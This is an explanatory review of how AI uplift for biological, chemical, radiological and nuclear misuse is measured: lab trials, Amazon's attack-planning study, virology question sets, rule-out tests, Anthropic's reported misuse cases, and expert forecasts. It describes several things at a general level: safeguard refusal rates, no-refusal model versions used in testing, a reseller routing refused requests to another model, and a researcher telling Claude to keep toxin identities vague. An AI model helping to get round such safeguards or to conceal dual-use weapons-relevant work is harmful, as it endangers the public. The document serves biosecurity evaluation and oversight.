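A smaller study had the opposite problem, in that its task left little room for AI to help, especially as experts gave hints to anyone who was stuck. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none with laboratory experience, to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five people with ChatGPT completed it at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three.

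Chance could easily explain the difference at the first attempt. If four of the ten people would have succeeded with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group 26% of the time. Because one person in the control group succeeded, the difference would have been statistically significant only if all five people in the AI group had succeeded.

Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore argue that such studies should collect detailed observations of where people get stuck, what mistakes they make and how AI contributes to them, rather than aim for statistical significance. When they were preparing the study, for instance, a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told people to press a red button on equipment that had no such button. An observation like this shows a weakness that a later model might not have, but it gives no estimate of uplift.

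They also recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. The risk, as the Active Site trial shows, is that the task is also too hard for nearly everyone with AI. Researchers then learn very little from the main outcome and have to rely on partial progress. Dividing the work into separate steps helps, and Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest letting people attempt each step even if they failed the one before.

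### Why AI helps more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect on tasks that people can do on a computer. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants had no scientific background and alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 had a technical background and could program, and most of them did a single task, either with AI or without it.

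AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times the accuracy, but the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.5. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it. Experts with only the internet scored 22%, although they had at most 30 minutes for each question.

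Much of the difference between the results of written tests and laboratory experiments probably comes from what participants have to do. In a written test, the model can produce the answer and the participant only has to pass it on. The models often did better alone than the novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, they scored 49% alone, while novices with AI scored 25%. In a laboratory, somebody still has to carry out the instructions and notice when something has gone wrong. A mistake there can also waste days of work, which is more serious than losing a mark on a test.

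The effect of AI also depends on what the control group has. AI gave no advantage on one of the eight problem sets, where the control group scored 58% and the AI group 53%. The researchers had given all participants the scientific paper that described the key method, so nobody needed help to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable. But the result still suggests that some of the uplift on other tasks came from AI helping people find the right source quickly.

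The computer study could also measure its effect more precisely, because some participants answered many questions, whereas the main outcome in the laboratory was a single success or failure for each person. However, only ten people took the written tests, and some participants had experience testing AI models, so they may have been better at using them than most novices.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology could benefit more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI's effect varied with earlier experience, but nearly all their participants were close to beginners. Righetti considers trials with teams of experts essential but much harder to run, partly because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder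 to define.

### Amazon's study of attack planning

The largest planning study covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested one of Amazon's models before its release. They invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. For the chemical, biological and radiological tasks, participants had to have taken a relevant university-level course without having finished a degree in the subject.

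Each participant received a description of a fictional attacker, a target and a budget, and wrote a plan. Experts then rated each plan four to six times for qualities such as accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether the writer had used the model. Nobody carried out the plans, so the likelihood of success is only the experts' opinion.

In the nuclear task, participants planned how to obtain nuclear material and smuggle it across a border. The result is therefore evidence about whether AI helps people plan a theft or purchase, but not about whether it helps them design a weapon.

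Amazon divided the participants in each domain into three groups. The first group planned with only the internet on the first day, then revised the plan with the model's help on the second. The second group used only the internet, for one day. The third group used the model from the start. Amazon could then separately test whether the model helped people write a new plan and whether it helped them improve an existing one.

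For each measure, it required the difference to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and to be at least 10% of the scale (ten percentage points on a scale from 0% to 100%). Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

The correction is needed because a study with many measures is likely to show some differences by chance. With 20 independent measures and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Amazon used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 measures, each would need a p-value below 0.25%.

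Only the radiological domain met Amazon's criteria for uplift:

| Domain | Model's instructions rated expert-level or better | Lowest average estimate that an AI-assisted plan would succeed in delivery | Uplift confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear (smuggling) | 26% | 8% | No |

The chemical results show why researchers need a control group. Experts rated most of the model's instructions as equal to an expert's, but the plans people wrote with the model were not materially better than those people wrote with the internet. In at least one domain, the model had significant effects in opposite directions on new and revised plans, which a study of only one kind of planning would have missed.

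Amazon's test is based on percentage points, so it can miss a large relative increase in a small chance of success. If the model tripled the estimated chance from 3% to 9%, the six-point increase would not count. In the biological domain, the lowest average estimate for AI-assisted plans was 7%, so even a rise from zero would have been too small to count on that rating. The model could still have passed on other measures, such as accuracy.

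Each comparison also used only some of the 527 participants. In the biological domain, Amazon compared 49 people who used the model from the start with 90 who had used only the internet. It balanced the groups by earlier experience with AI, but does not say in the main text of the study that assignment was random. No group spent a second day revising its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on that day might have come from having more time. The extra time would make uplift look larger, whereas the strict double test makes uplift harder to confirm.

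Before releasing the model more widely, Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding training examples aimed at the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updating the system that filters the model's conversations. When it tested the model again, the results no longer exceeded the thresholds. However, a model can pass a second test while still giving some help, if that help is too small or too uncertain to count.

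### Trials of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with a model from 2026, but there are results for written work. Anthropic ran two uplift trials with Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected users in April 2026. One covered virology protocols and the other a catastrophic biological scenario.

According to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's report, protocols that people wrote with this model contained 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 in those written with Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores in the virology trial ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for people who used the new model as an agent that could carry out a series of steps by itself. These figures are second-hand, so they need some caution. They suggest that help with written protocols is improving quickly, although a typical protocol still contained several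 critical failures.

Laboratory trials lag behind model releases because they take so long. Righetti reports that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Developers released four new leading models during the trial. A company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

He proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers apply to each model. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials, since a trial costs about as much as some written biology tests and adding another model to it is fairly cheap. But a developer following his plan would sometimes release a model before the next trial had finished. He accepts this only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the developer can still strengthen the safeguards after release, which a company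 that publishes a model's weights cannot do.

### Who has to prove what

Peppin and colleagues reviewed the evidence at the end of 2024 and concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate biological risk. They argued that studies with an internet control group had found no statistically significant uplift. Like Sundaram, they argued that getting information is only an early step in an attack and does not replace practical skill. They criticised developers for publishing too little about their methods, and noted that one company, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in most of the studies. Some of the group worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, and others for universities and research institutes.

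Peppin and colleagues' point about practical skill has held up well. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found that models that did very well in written tests gave people little or no uplift in finishing laboratory work. Peppin and colleagues had asked for research that covered more of the risk chain than access to information, and the trial is a step in that direction.

Their argument about information looks weaker now. Zhang and colleagues found that models from 2025 had a large effect on computer tasks, some of which require design and analysis as well as looking things up. The argument had a problem even in 2024, because a study with 15 teams could have missed an important effect and found no significant difference.

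The remaining disagreement is about what to assume when the evidence is weak. Peppin and colleagues want sound evidence of a risk before governments build policy around it. Zhang and colleagues want developers and governments either to show that a model does not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or to introduce much stronger safeguards. After an inconclusive trial, the first approach would allow a release but the second would not.

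A significance test treats "no effect" as true until the data are very unlikely under that assumption. Researchers have good reasons to do this when they publish a discovery, since a false one can mislead other scientists for years. In a release decision, however, missing a real danger may be the worse error. If missing a dangerous model were 20 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, the safeguards would be worth adding whenever the probability of danger was above 1 in 21, or about 5%. A trial could leave the probability far above that level without producing a significant result.

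False alarms still matter, because unnecessary safeguards can stop a model from answering legitimate scientific questions. If developers reacted to every difference that might be real, they would restrict many harmless models, particularly if they measured dozens of outcomes. Romero-Severson and colleagues avoid the problem by saying that uplift studies do not currently have to produce a single yes-or-no answer. That is reasonable for researchers studying how AI changes people's work, but a developer has to decide whether to release a model.

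One solution is to reverse the test, as medical researchers do when they want to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The developer would state in advance the largest uplift it would accept, and would then have to show that the whole plausible range of uplift lay below that limit. The combined estimate from the Active Site trial has an interval that ends at 2.62, so it would pass if the limit were three times the success rate without AI but fail if the limit were two times that rate.

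Reversing the test would also change developers' incentives. With an ordinary significance test, a smaller trial is more likely to find no significant effect and so make a model look safe. With the reversed test, a small trial gives a wide interval and the model fails, so the developer has a reason to recruit more people. Choosing the limit would be difficult, because it requires judging how much harm a given uplift could cause.

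Righetti advises developers to prepare safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous requests can take months to build, so a company that waits for a positive result may have to choose between delaying its model and releasing it with safeguards that nobody has tested properly.

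## Tests of the models themselves and monitoring of their users

Laboratory trials are slow, so most of the evidence available at release comes from tests of the model alone, with no control group of people working without it. After release, a developer that hosts the model can also monitor how people use it.

### Question sets

Several developers use the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure practical knowledge of laboratory work. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover problems such as why an experiment failed. SecureBio included questions about methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, but left out overtly hazardous material.

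Expert virologists score about 22% on the Virology Capabilities Test, even though they answer questions within their own speciality, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The best score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold in that time, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than the score of any expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for OpenAI's next flagship model, from mid-2026.

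The answer format has a large effect on these scores. SecureBio recommends requiring the model to select every correct option. With five options, a random guess is right one time in five if there is a single correct answer, but only one time in 31 if any combination could be correct. OpenAI used the single-answer format, with a slightly different set of questions, in its report on o3. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that when SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version was probably no longer useful for distinguishing between the two models.

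SecureBio reports a score of 52.0% plus or minus 0.3 points for GPT-5.5. That range appears to reflect only variation between repeated runs on the same questions. If the 322 questions are treated as a sample of a wider field of laboratory problems, the score also has a sampling error of up to about 5.5 points either way (1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48 / 322)). Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) acknowledges that the confidence intervals for its own biological tests mix these two kinds of uncertainty. A rise from 52% to 54% is therefore only weak evidence that a model has become better at virology in general.

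### Expert probing and agent tasks

A fixed set of questions tests only what its writers thought to ask, so testers also let experts question the model freely. Three biologists with a combined 36 years of laboratory experience spent about 22 hours in conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When they gave the model the aim and samples of a real study, it proposed experiments that largely matched those the researchers had done. The researchers had not published that work, so the model is unlikely to have copied the plan.

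SecureBio concluded that the model is probably of limited value to novices, because it gives general direction but withholds practical detail, though it may help experienced people. This is informed opinion, since nobody compared people with and without access to the model. Three other experts might have asked different questions and formed a different impression.

In agent tasks, the model receives tools and a goal and works through several steps by itself. In one set of tasks, it must rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers that describe them. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered 82% of the original tools' performance on average. Such tasks are closer to real research than a quiz is, but they still take place entirely on a computer. SecureBio's experts found that the model needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited.

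Refusals complicate all three kinds of test. GPT-5.5 refused so many of the steps in a protein-design exercise that the testers could conclude little about its ability. Developers therefore often supply a second version that does not refuse. On one biosecurity task, such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a record, while the version intended for release refused the task. Testing both versions shows what the model could do if its safeguards failed as well as what an ordinary user would get. SecureBio also tested the safeguards after the model's limited release. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests, compared with more than 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of harmless ones.

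A developer can also compare its model with other models. Meta tested Code World Model, a programming model, against three open-weight models from Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Alibaba. It performed at or below their level on the biological tests, and Meta released the weights because it judged that they added no significant risk. This argument about marginal risk depends on the comparison still holding after release. Meta did not test the effects of retraining the model for harmful purposes, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is less safe for open weights, since one skilled person could retrain the model and pass it on to others.

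### What a high score leaves open

A model that answers laboratory questions well can still be of little use to someone who cannot carry out its advice. Written tests can include questions about tacit knowledge, but they cannot reproduce the experience of handling a culture that is going wrong. In the Active Site trial, models with very good test scores did not help more novices finish the core laboratory tasks. But lack of hands-on skill may matter less for simple work. In a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people, Anthropic found no sign that AI helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet.

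A model's test score doesn't show whether its users have the materials for an attack or want to carry one out. They would also need persistence, because most laboratory projects fail several times before they work.

### How a rule-out test works

Low scores are often more informative than high ones. A model that cannot answer easy questions about a task is unlikely to be much help with the task itself. Developers rely on this in a rule-out test, which they use to show that a model is below a capability threshold. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, give an invented example, which the following steps use:

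1. The developer states its threat model. Here it is a small group of novices with modest funds, whose main obstacle is a lack of specialised laboratory skill.
2. It names an ability that a model would need to remove that obstacle, such as giving laboratory advice at the level of someone with a doctorate.
3. It chooses a test that is easier than giving such advice in practice. Multiple-choice questions about failed experiments would do, because any model able to guide a struggling novice should answer them well.
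4. It sets a limit before running the test and registers it with an outside body. In the example the limit is 60%, the score of science undergraduates.
5. It tests the model without refusals and with the instructions and tools that get the best out of it. Otherwise a low score might reflect poor testing.

A score below 60% is then strong evidence that the model lacks the ability. Because the test was easier than the real task, a score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has it, and the developer has to investigate further.

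Some invented numbers show how unequal the two results are. Suppose the developer begins by giving a 20% probability to the model having the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would reach the limit 99% of the time, and a model without it would do so half the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability becomes:

- after a score below the limit, (0.2 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.5%
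- after a score at or above it, (0.2 × 0.99) / (0.2 × 0.99 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 33%

The low score nearly settles the matter, while the high score still leaves odds of two to one that the model lacks the ability.

A test becomes saturated when nearly every new model does well on it. If models without the dangerous ability also reached the limit 99% of the time, a high score would leave the probability of the ability at its starting value of 20%. The developer could no longer rule the ability out, but it would have no new evidence that the model had it. "We can no longer rule this out" therefore describes the tests as much as the model. It doesn't show that the model is dangerous, but it does mean that the developer has lost its main reason for believing the model was safe.

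In 2025 Anthropic "could no longer confidently rule out" that Claude Opus 4 would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons, and it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its 2025 models as well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but the company does not give the same assurance for its current models. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as capable of helping with known chemical and biological weapons, though not with new ones. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, explains that Anthropic now asks whether a model can replace expert researchers or considerably speed up their work.

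That question is harder to answer with a rule-out test. The score of human novices is a natural limit for a test about novices, but once a model has beaten every expert who took a test, no human score can serve as the limit. SecureBio has a harder set of 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists in the world have, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, again above every expert. Few people are qualified to write harder questions or check the answers.

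### Nuclear tests and government evidence

These examples are all biological, partly because tests of nuclear knowledge are much harder to publish. Virologists describe most of their methods in journals, so testers can write questions from open sources and check the answers with university scientists. Much of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons is classified, and American law treats it as secret no matter who produces it. The people who write and mark the questions may therefore need security clearances, and even confirming that a model's answer is correct could disclose a secret. One Anthropic system card, the report that accompanies a new model, has less than a page on radiological and nuclear risks and more than five on the biological tests.

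Anthropic says that governments also have distinctive knowledge of threat actors' plans and intentions, and it works with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute before releases. A developer may know that its model can explain a difficult step but not whether any group that wants to take that step is stuck on it. An intelligence agency that knows about such a group may not know what the newest model can do. This gap in knowledge is probably widest for nuclear terrorism, where the most useful evidence is about who is trying to obtain nuclear material.

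The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, proposes three levels of disclosure for biological tests in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. Developers would publish a study's main findings and limitations, share fully specified threat models within trusted networks, and keep a model's specific weaknesses private. A similar arrangement could work for nuclear tests, although much less would be published.

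### What developers leave out of their reports

STREAM is a standard for reporting on tests that use chemical and biological question sets, which McCaslin and colleagues developed with comments from 23 experts. Its 28 criteria cover how a test relates to a threat model, how the questions and marking scheme were developed, which version of the model the developer tested and with which safeguards, how much the scores vary, how well people do on the questions, and how the developer interprets the results. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's confirmation.

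Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from the spring of 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted 23 criteria rather than 28, apparently because some are alternatives, such as those for human and for automatic marking. Sixteen of the 23 were met in full or in part by at least one report, but the other seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or a result that would have shown the developer's conclusion to be wrong. For Claude Opus 4, for instance, Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers could not tell whether the questions required reasoning or only recall of facts.

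The Gemini report also left out the scores of human experts. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was imperfect, because the experts had taken the virology test in a harder format than Gemini had.

The most serious gap is probably that the reports don't say what result would have changed the developer's mind. A rule-out test depends on setting the limit in advance, because a developer that chooses it afterwards can always find an interpretation that allows the release. But the three developers wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies published too little to compare. McCaslin and colleagues also warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is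 safe, since a report can meet every criterion while describing a badly flawed test.

### Anthropic's five biological cases

Tests cannot show whether anyone would use a model to cause harm, so evidence from real users is valuable. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five biological cases, though most of the report is about other subjects, such as cyberattacks and fraud. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no other company has published evidence that people might be misusing that company's own platform to develop biological weapons.

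| Subject of the research | What Claude did | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible | Edited research documents | Blocked the grant application, but not the later editing |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing for several weeks | Confined the work to the weakest models |
| How poxviruses evade the immune system | Drafted a full grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
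| Molecules based on animal venoms, with the stated aim of new medicines | Helped build a database and design software | Largely allowed it |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Helped with computer design and progress reports | Largely allowed it |

Anthropic banned the accounts, but it does not claim that the researchers meant any harm. All five projects could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they had reached Claude from countries where it does not offer it. Anyone in such a country has to hide their location to use Claude, so hiding it is weaker evidence of a hostile purpose than it would otherwise be.

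Other details are more worrying. A military institute was to carry out the work on the mosquito-borne virus, and the researcher in the last case told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in official progress reports. The researcher might still have had ordinary reasons for confidentiality. But researchers can also describe their purpose honestly and be contributing to a weapons programme without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

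Most uplift trials assume the threat is a novice with little training, but the users in these cases were working scientists, several with state support. Anthropic judged that Claude had given the bird flu researcher mainly clerical help. It considers the cases evidence that state-linked institutions use its models for dual-use research, but says explicitly that they are not evidence of an imminent attack with Claude's help. The cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because Anthropic selected them as notable examples. Anthropic also mentions one broader search, of 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, which found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

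### Can anyone check the report?

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, partly because naming the scientists could put them in danger. Without those names, outsiders cannot check its account. Combs's *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* quotes a user of the social network X who complained that the media uncritically repeat claims from Anthropic that nobody can verify. It also mentions accusations that AI companies spread panic to show how powerful their models are. An anonymous post is poor evidence that anything in the report is false, but the complaint about verification is fair. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, for example, relies on the company's report for its account of the cases.

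Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusions, since it recommends programmes that give vetted users access to advanced biological abilities and sells such access itself. But it also reported that the operator of the service behind the first case was back within days of the ban, and that filters allowed most of the work in three of the five cases. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have omitted these embarrassing facts. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the first case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected. If one of them publicly confirmed the main facts, as STREAM suggests for sensitive test results, readers would have to take less on trust.

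### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate detector mostly flags innocent people if malicious users are rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, 10 of whom are planning a biological attack. Its detector catches 99% of malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones.

- Malicious users flagged: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- Innocent users flagged: 99,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

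Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is therefore malicious, compared with one in ten million among all users. A flag may justify withholding an answer, but it would not justify calling the police. If a person spent ten minutes on each flagged account, the checks would take nearly 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people.

A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If it were equally accurate, about 10 malicious users and 100 innocent ones would still be flagged, so about one flag in 11 would be correct. But real checks tend to make the same mistakes. A vaccine researcher whose questions trigger an automatic filter may also alarm a human reviewer, for the same reasons. Information of a different kind, such as who employs the user, is more useful than a second look at the same text. OpenAI also uses systems that search for patterns across conversations,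 because a single exchange may not reveal the danger.

The service could not estimate how many malicious users it has by counting flags. It would expect about 100,010 flags with 10 malicious users and about 100,000 with none, but chance alone would commonly move the total by about 300 in either direction. A developer can still use flags to find individual cases.

### What monitoring cannot see

Nobody monitors a model that people run on their own computers. Once a developer has published the weights, it learns about misuse only if somebody reports it or an attack occurs. The number of cases that companies detect on the models they host could therefore fall because fewer people are attempting attacks, or because the people attempting them have moved to open-weight models.

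Developers can't fully monitor the use of hosted models either. Some customers' contracts prevent the developer from keeping their conversations, and one account can belong to a reseller with many users. In the first of its five cases, Anthropic found that the reseller used another company's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Each company then sees only part of a project, and that part may look harmless. Anthropic can describe only the misuse it found and cannot know what share of the total this is.

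Much of what matters also happens outside the chat. Anthropic inferred from the labels on some data that the bird flu group probably had physical samples of the virus, but it could not observe the group's laboratory work. Users sometimes reveal more, as in a conventional weapons case where people developing a guided rocket test-fired it and came back to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. A biological project might give no such signal. If a user plans an experiment with a model and then stops writing, the developer may not be able to tell whether the user gave up or began the experiment.

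## Expert judgement and forecasts

Tests and monitoring do not give the probability that somebody will use a model to carry out an attack, so people have to estimate it. Governments and researchers have asked experts for similar estimates for decades, and some of those estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### The Lugar survey

In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent questionnaires to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 of them replied. He published their estimates of the chance of four kinds of attack in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). The table gives the median (the middle answer), followed by the mean.

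| Attack | Within 5 years (median / mean) | Within 10 years (median / mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 10% / 16.4% | 20% / 29.2% |
| Major biological attack | 10% / 19.7% | 20% / 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack | 15% / 20.1% | 15% / 30.5% |
| Radiological attack on a large part of a city | 25% / 27.1% | 40% / 39.8% |

Lugar concluded that the chance of at least one such attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. By 2015 there had been no nuclear or radiological attack of this kind, and no biological attack that killed large numbers of people. It is less clear whether there had been a chemical one. Al-Qaeda in Iraq set off bombs containing chlorine in 2007, but Lugar had asked about a "major" attack with "numerous fatalities" without saying how many deaths that meant.

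The individual five-year estimates could be valid even if no attack occurred, since an event with a 20% chance fails to happen four times in five. A writer on the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore too harsh in remarking, after four quiet years, that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for them to be valid. Lugar's combined estimate of 70% for the decade is easier to judge. If the chlorine bombs do not count, the decade was quiet. The chance of a quiet decade was 30% if Lugar's figure was right and 90% if the true risk was 10%. The outcome therefore favours 10% over 70% by three to one, which is useful evidence but far from conclusive.

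The experts also estimated how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and their median answer was four within ten years. North Korea, which first tested one in 2006, was the only country that did. Only eight of the 77 people who answered had expected fewer than two new nuclear states. This suggests that the group was too pessimistic in general. Lugar had picked people whose opinions he valued, and he said the survey was not a scientific poll. Nearly four fifths of the respondents thought their governments spent too little on the problem.

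The figures that reached the public were higher than most of the experts' own estimates. Lugar's press release, reproduced in beSpacific's *Lugar Releases New Report on WMD Threats and Responses*, gave a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, which was the mean of 79 responses. Four respondents had answered 100%, and their answers account for about five of the 29 percentage points. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) collected later works that cited the survey, including a thesis that repeated the combined 50% figure as the view of leading experts.

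### How to ask for a probability

Lugar asked each person once for a single number about loosely defined events. Researchers have since developed better ways to elicit judgements from experts in a form that others can use and check.

Structured methods for eliciting expert judgement begin with a question that can be settled later without argument. "A major biological attack" is too vague, while "an epidemic that people cause and that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028" leaves much less room for dispute. These methods also ask for a range as well as a best guess. An expert might give a 5% quantile, a value they think the true answer has only a 5% chance of falling below, along with 50% and 95% quantiles. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses a procedure called IDEA, in which experts consider the lowest and highest plausible values before giving a best guess and saying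 how confident they are in the range. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence, since people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it.

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to test whether experts' ranges can be trusted. The analyst adds calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts do not. If an expert gives 90% ranges for ten such quantities, about one true value should fall outside them. A well-calibrated expert would miss five or more of the ten only about once in 600 times, so an expert who does this is almost certainly overconfident. Cooke's method gives the most weight to experts whose ranges are both well calibrated and narrow, and can ignore the worst calibrated. It works less well for AI misuse because nobody has a stock of past AI-assisted attacks to write calibration questions about. Analysts have to use questions on related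 subjects and hope that experts who are well calibrated on those are also well calibrated on AI misuse.

In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Their estimates usually move closer together. This is an improvement if they have learned from one another, but they may only have conformed to the group. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) let experts discuss each scenario but told them not to reveal their estimates, because agreement from social pressure makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

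Researchers can also ask for conditional forecasts, such as the chance of an epidemic if AI reaches a certain ability. An expert's answers should then fit together:

P(epidemic) = P(ability) × P(epidemic if ability) + P(no ability) × P(epidemic if no ability)

The overall forecast must therefore lie between the two conditional ones. However, a conditional forecast can reflect more than the effects of the ability itself. An expert who learns that AI has gained the ability early might expect more epidemics because the model helps attackers, but also because AI must be advancing faster than the expert had thought. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs an estimate of only the first effect.

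Good elicitation takes a lot of experts' time, so some researchers ask language models to stand in for them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* reports a Delphi study with people and a simulated one with models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), an account of a workshop, describes interest in this shortcut and concern that nobody has validated it. If the models agreed with human experts, that would be limited reassurance, because groups of human experts disagree with one another.

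### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, to estimate the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Assuming the minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, this is an increase from 300 to 1,500 expected deaths a year.

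The experts' median forecast was 1.25% for a world in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if companies protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit that ran the study, says this scenario also assumed that the most advanced models had closed weights. The experts therefore expected the whole package to remove about nine tenths of the added risk. A developer controls only part of the package, and we cannot tell from the 0.4% forecast how much of the benefit would remain without the law.

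Surprisingly, the experts gave a higher forecast for a model that does well in a written test than for one that helps half of non-experts to make a virus, which is a far more direct danger. They may have assumed that a model with such a test score would also have many other dangerous abilities.

Most of them also thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025.

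The summary gives medians with confidence intervals, which indicate how precisely the survey measured each median, not how much the experts disagreed. In a later survey by the Institute that asked a similar question, the median was again 0.3% a year, but a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference between the quartiles.

Righetti estimates that AI help raises the risk from lone attackers by a similar factor. His estimates are not independent evidence, however, because he helped write the 2025 study and the Institute helped run a forecasting survey for his work.

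### Forecasting the Active Site trial

The later survey also included a forecast that researchers could check within months. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices in the Active Site laboratory trial would complete all three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 were biosecurity experts and 17 were virologists.

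| | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result of the trial | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were closest to the trial results, followed by the biosecurity experts' and then the virologists'. The virologists' main mistake was about novices rather than AI, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard routine laboratory work is for a beginner. Their median forecasts implied that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' implied a doubling. In the trial, success was 0.79 times as likely with AI, so the virologists were arguably closer on the effect of AI.

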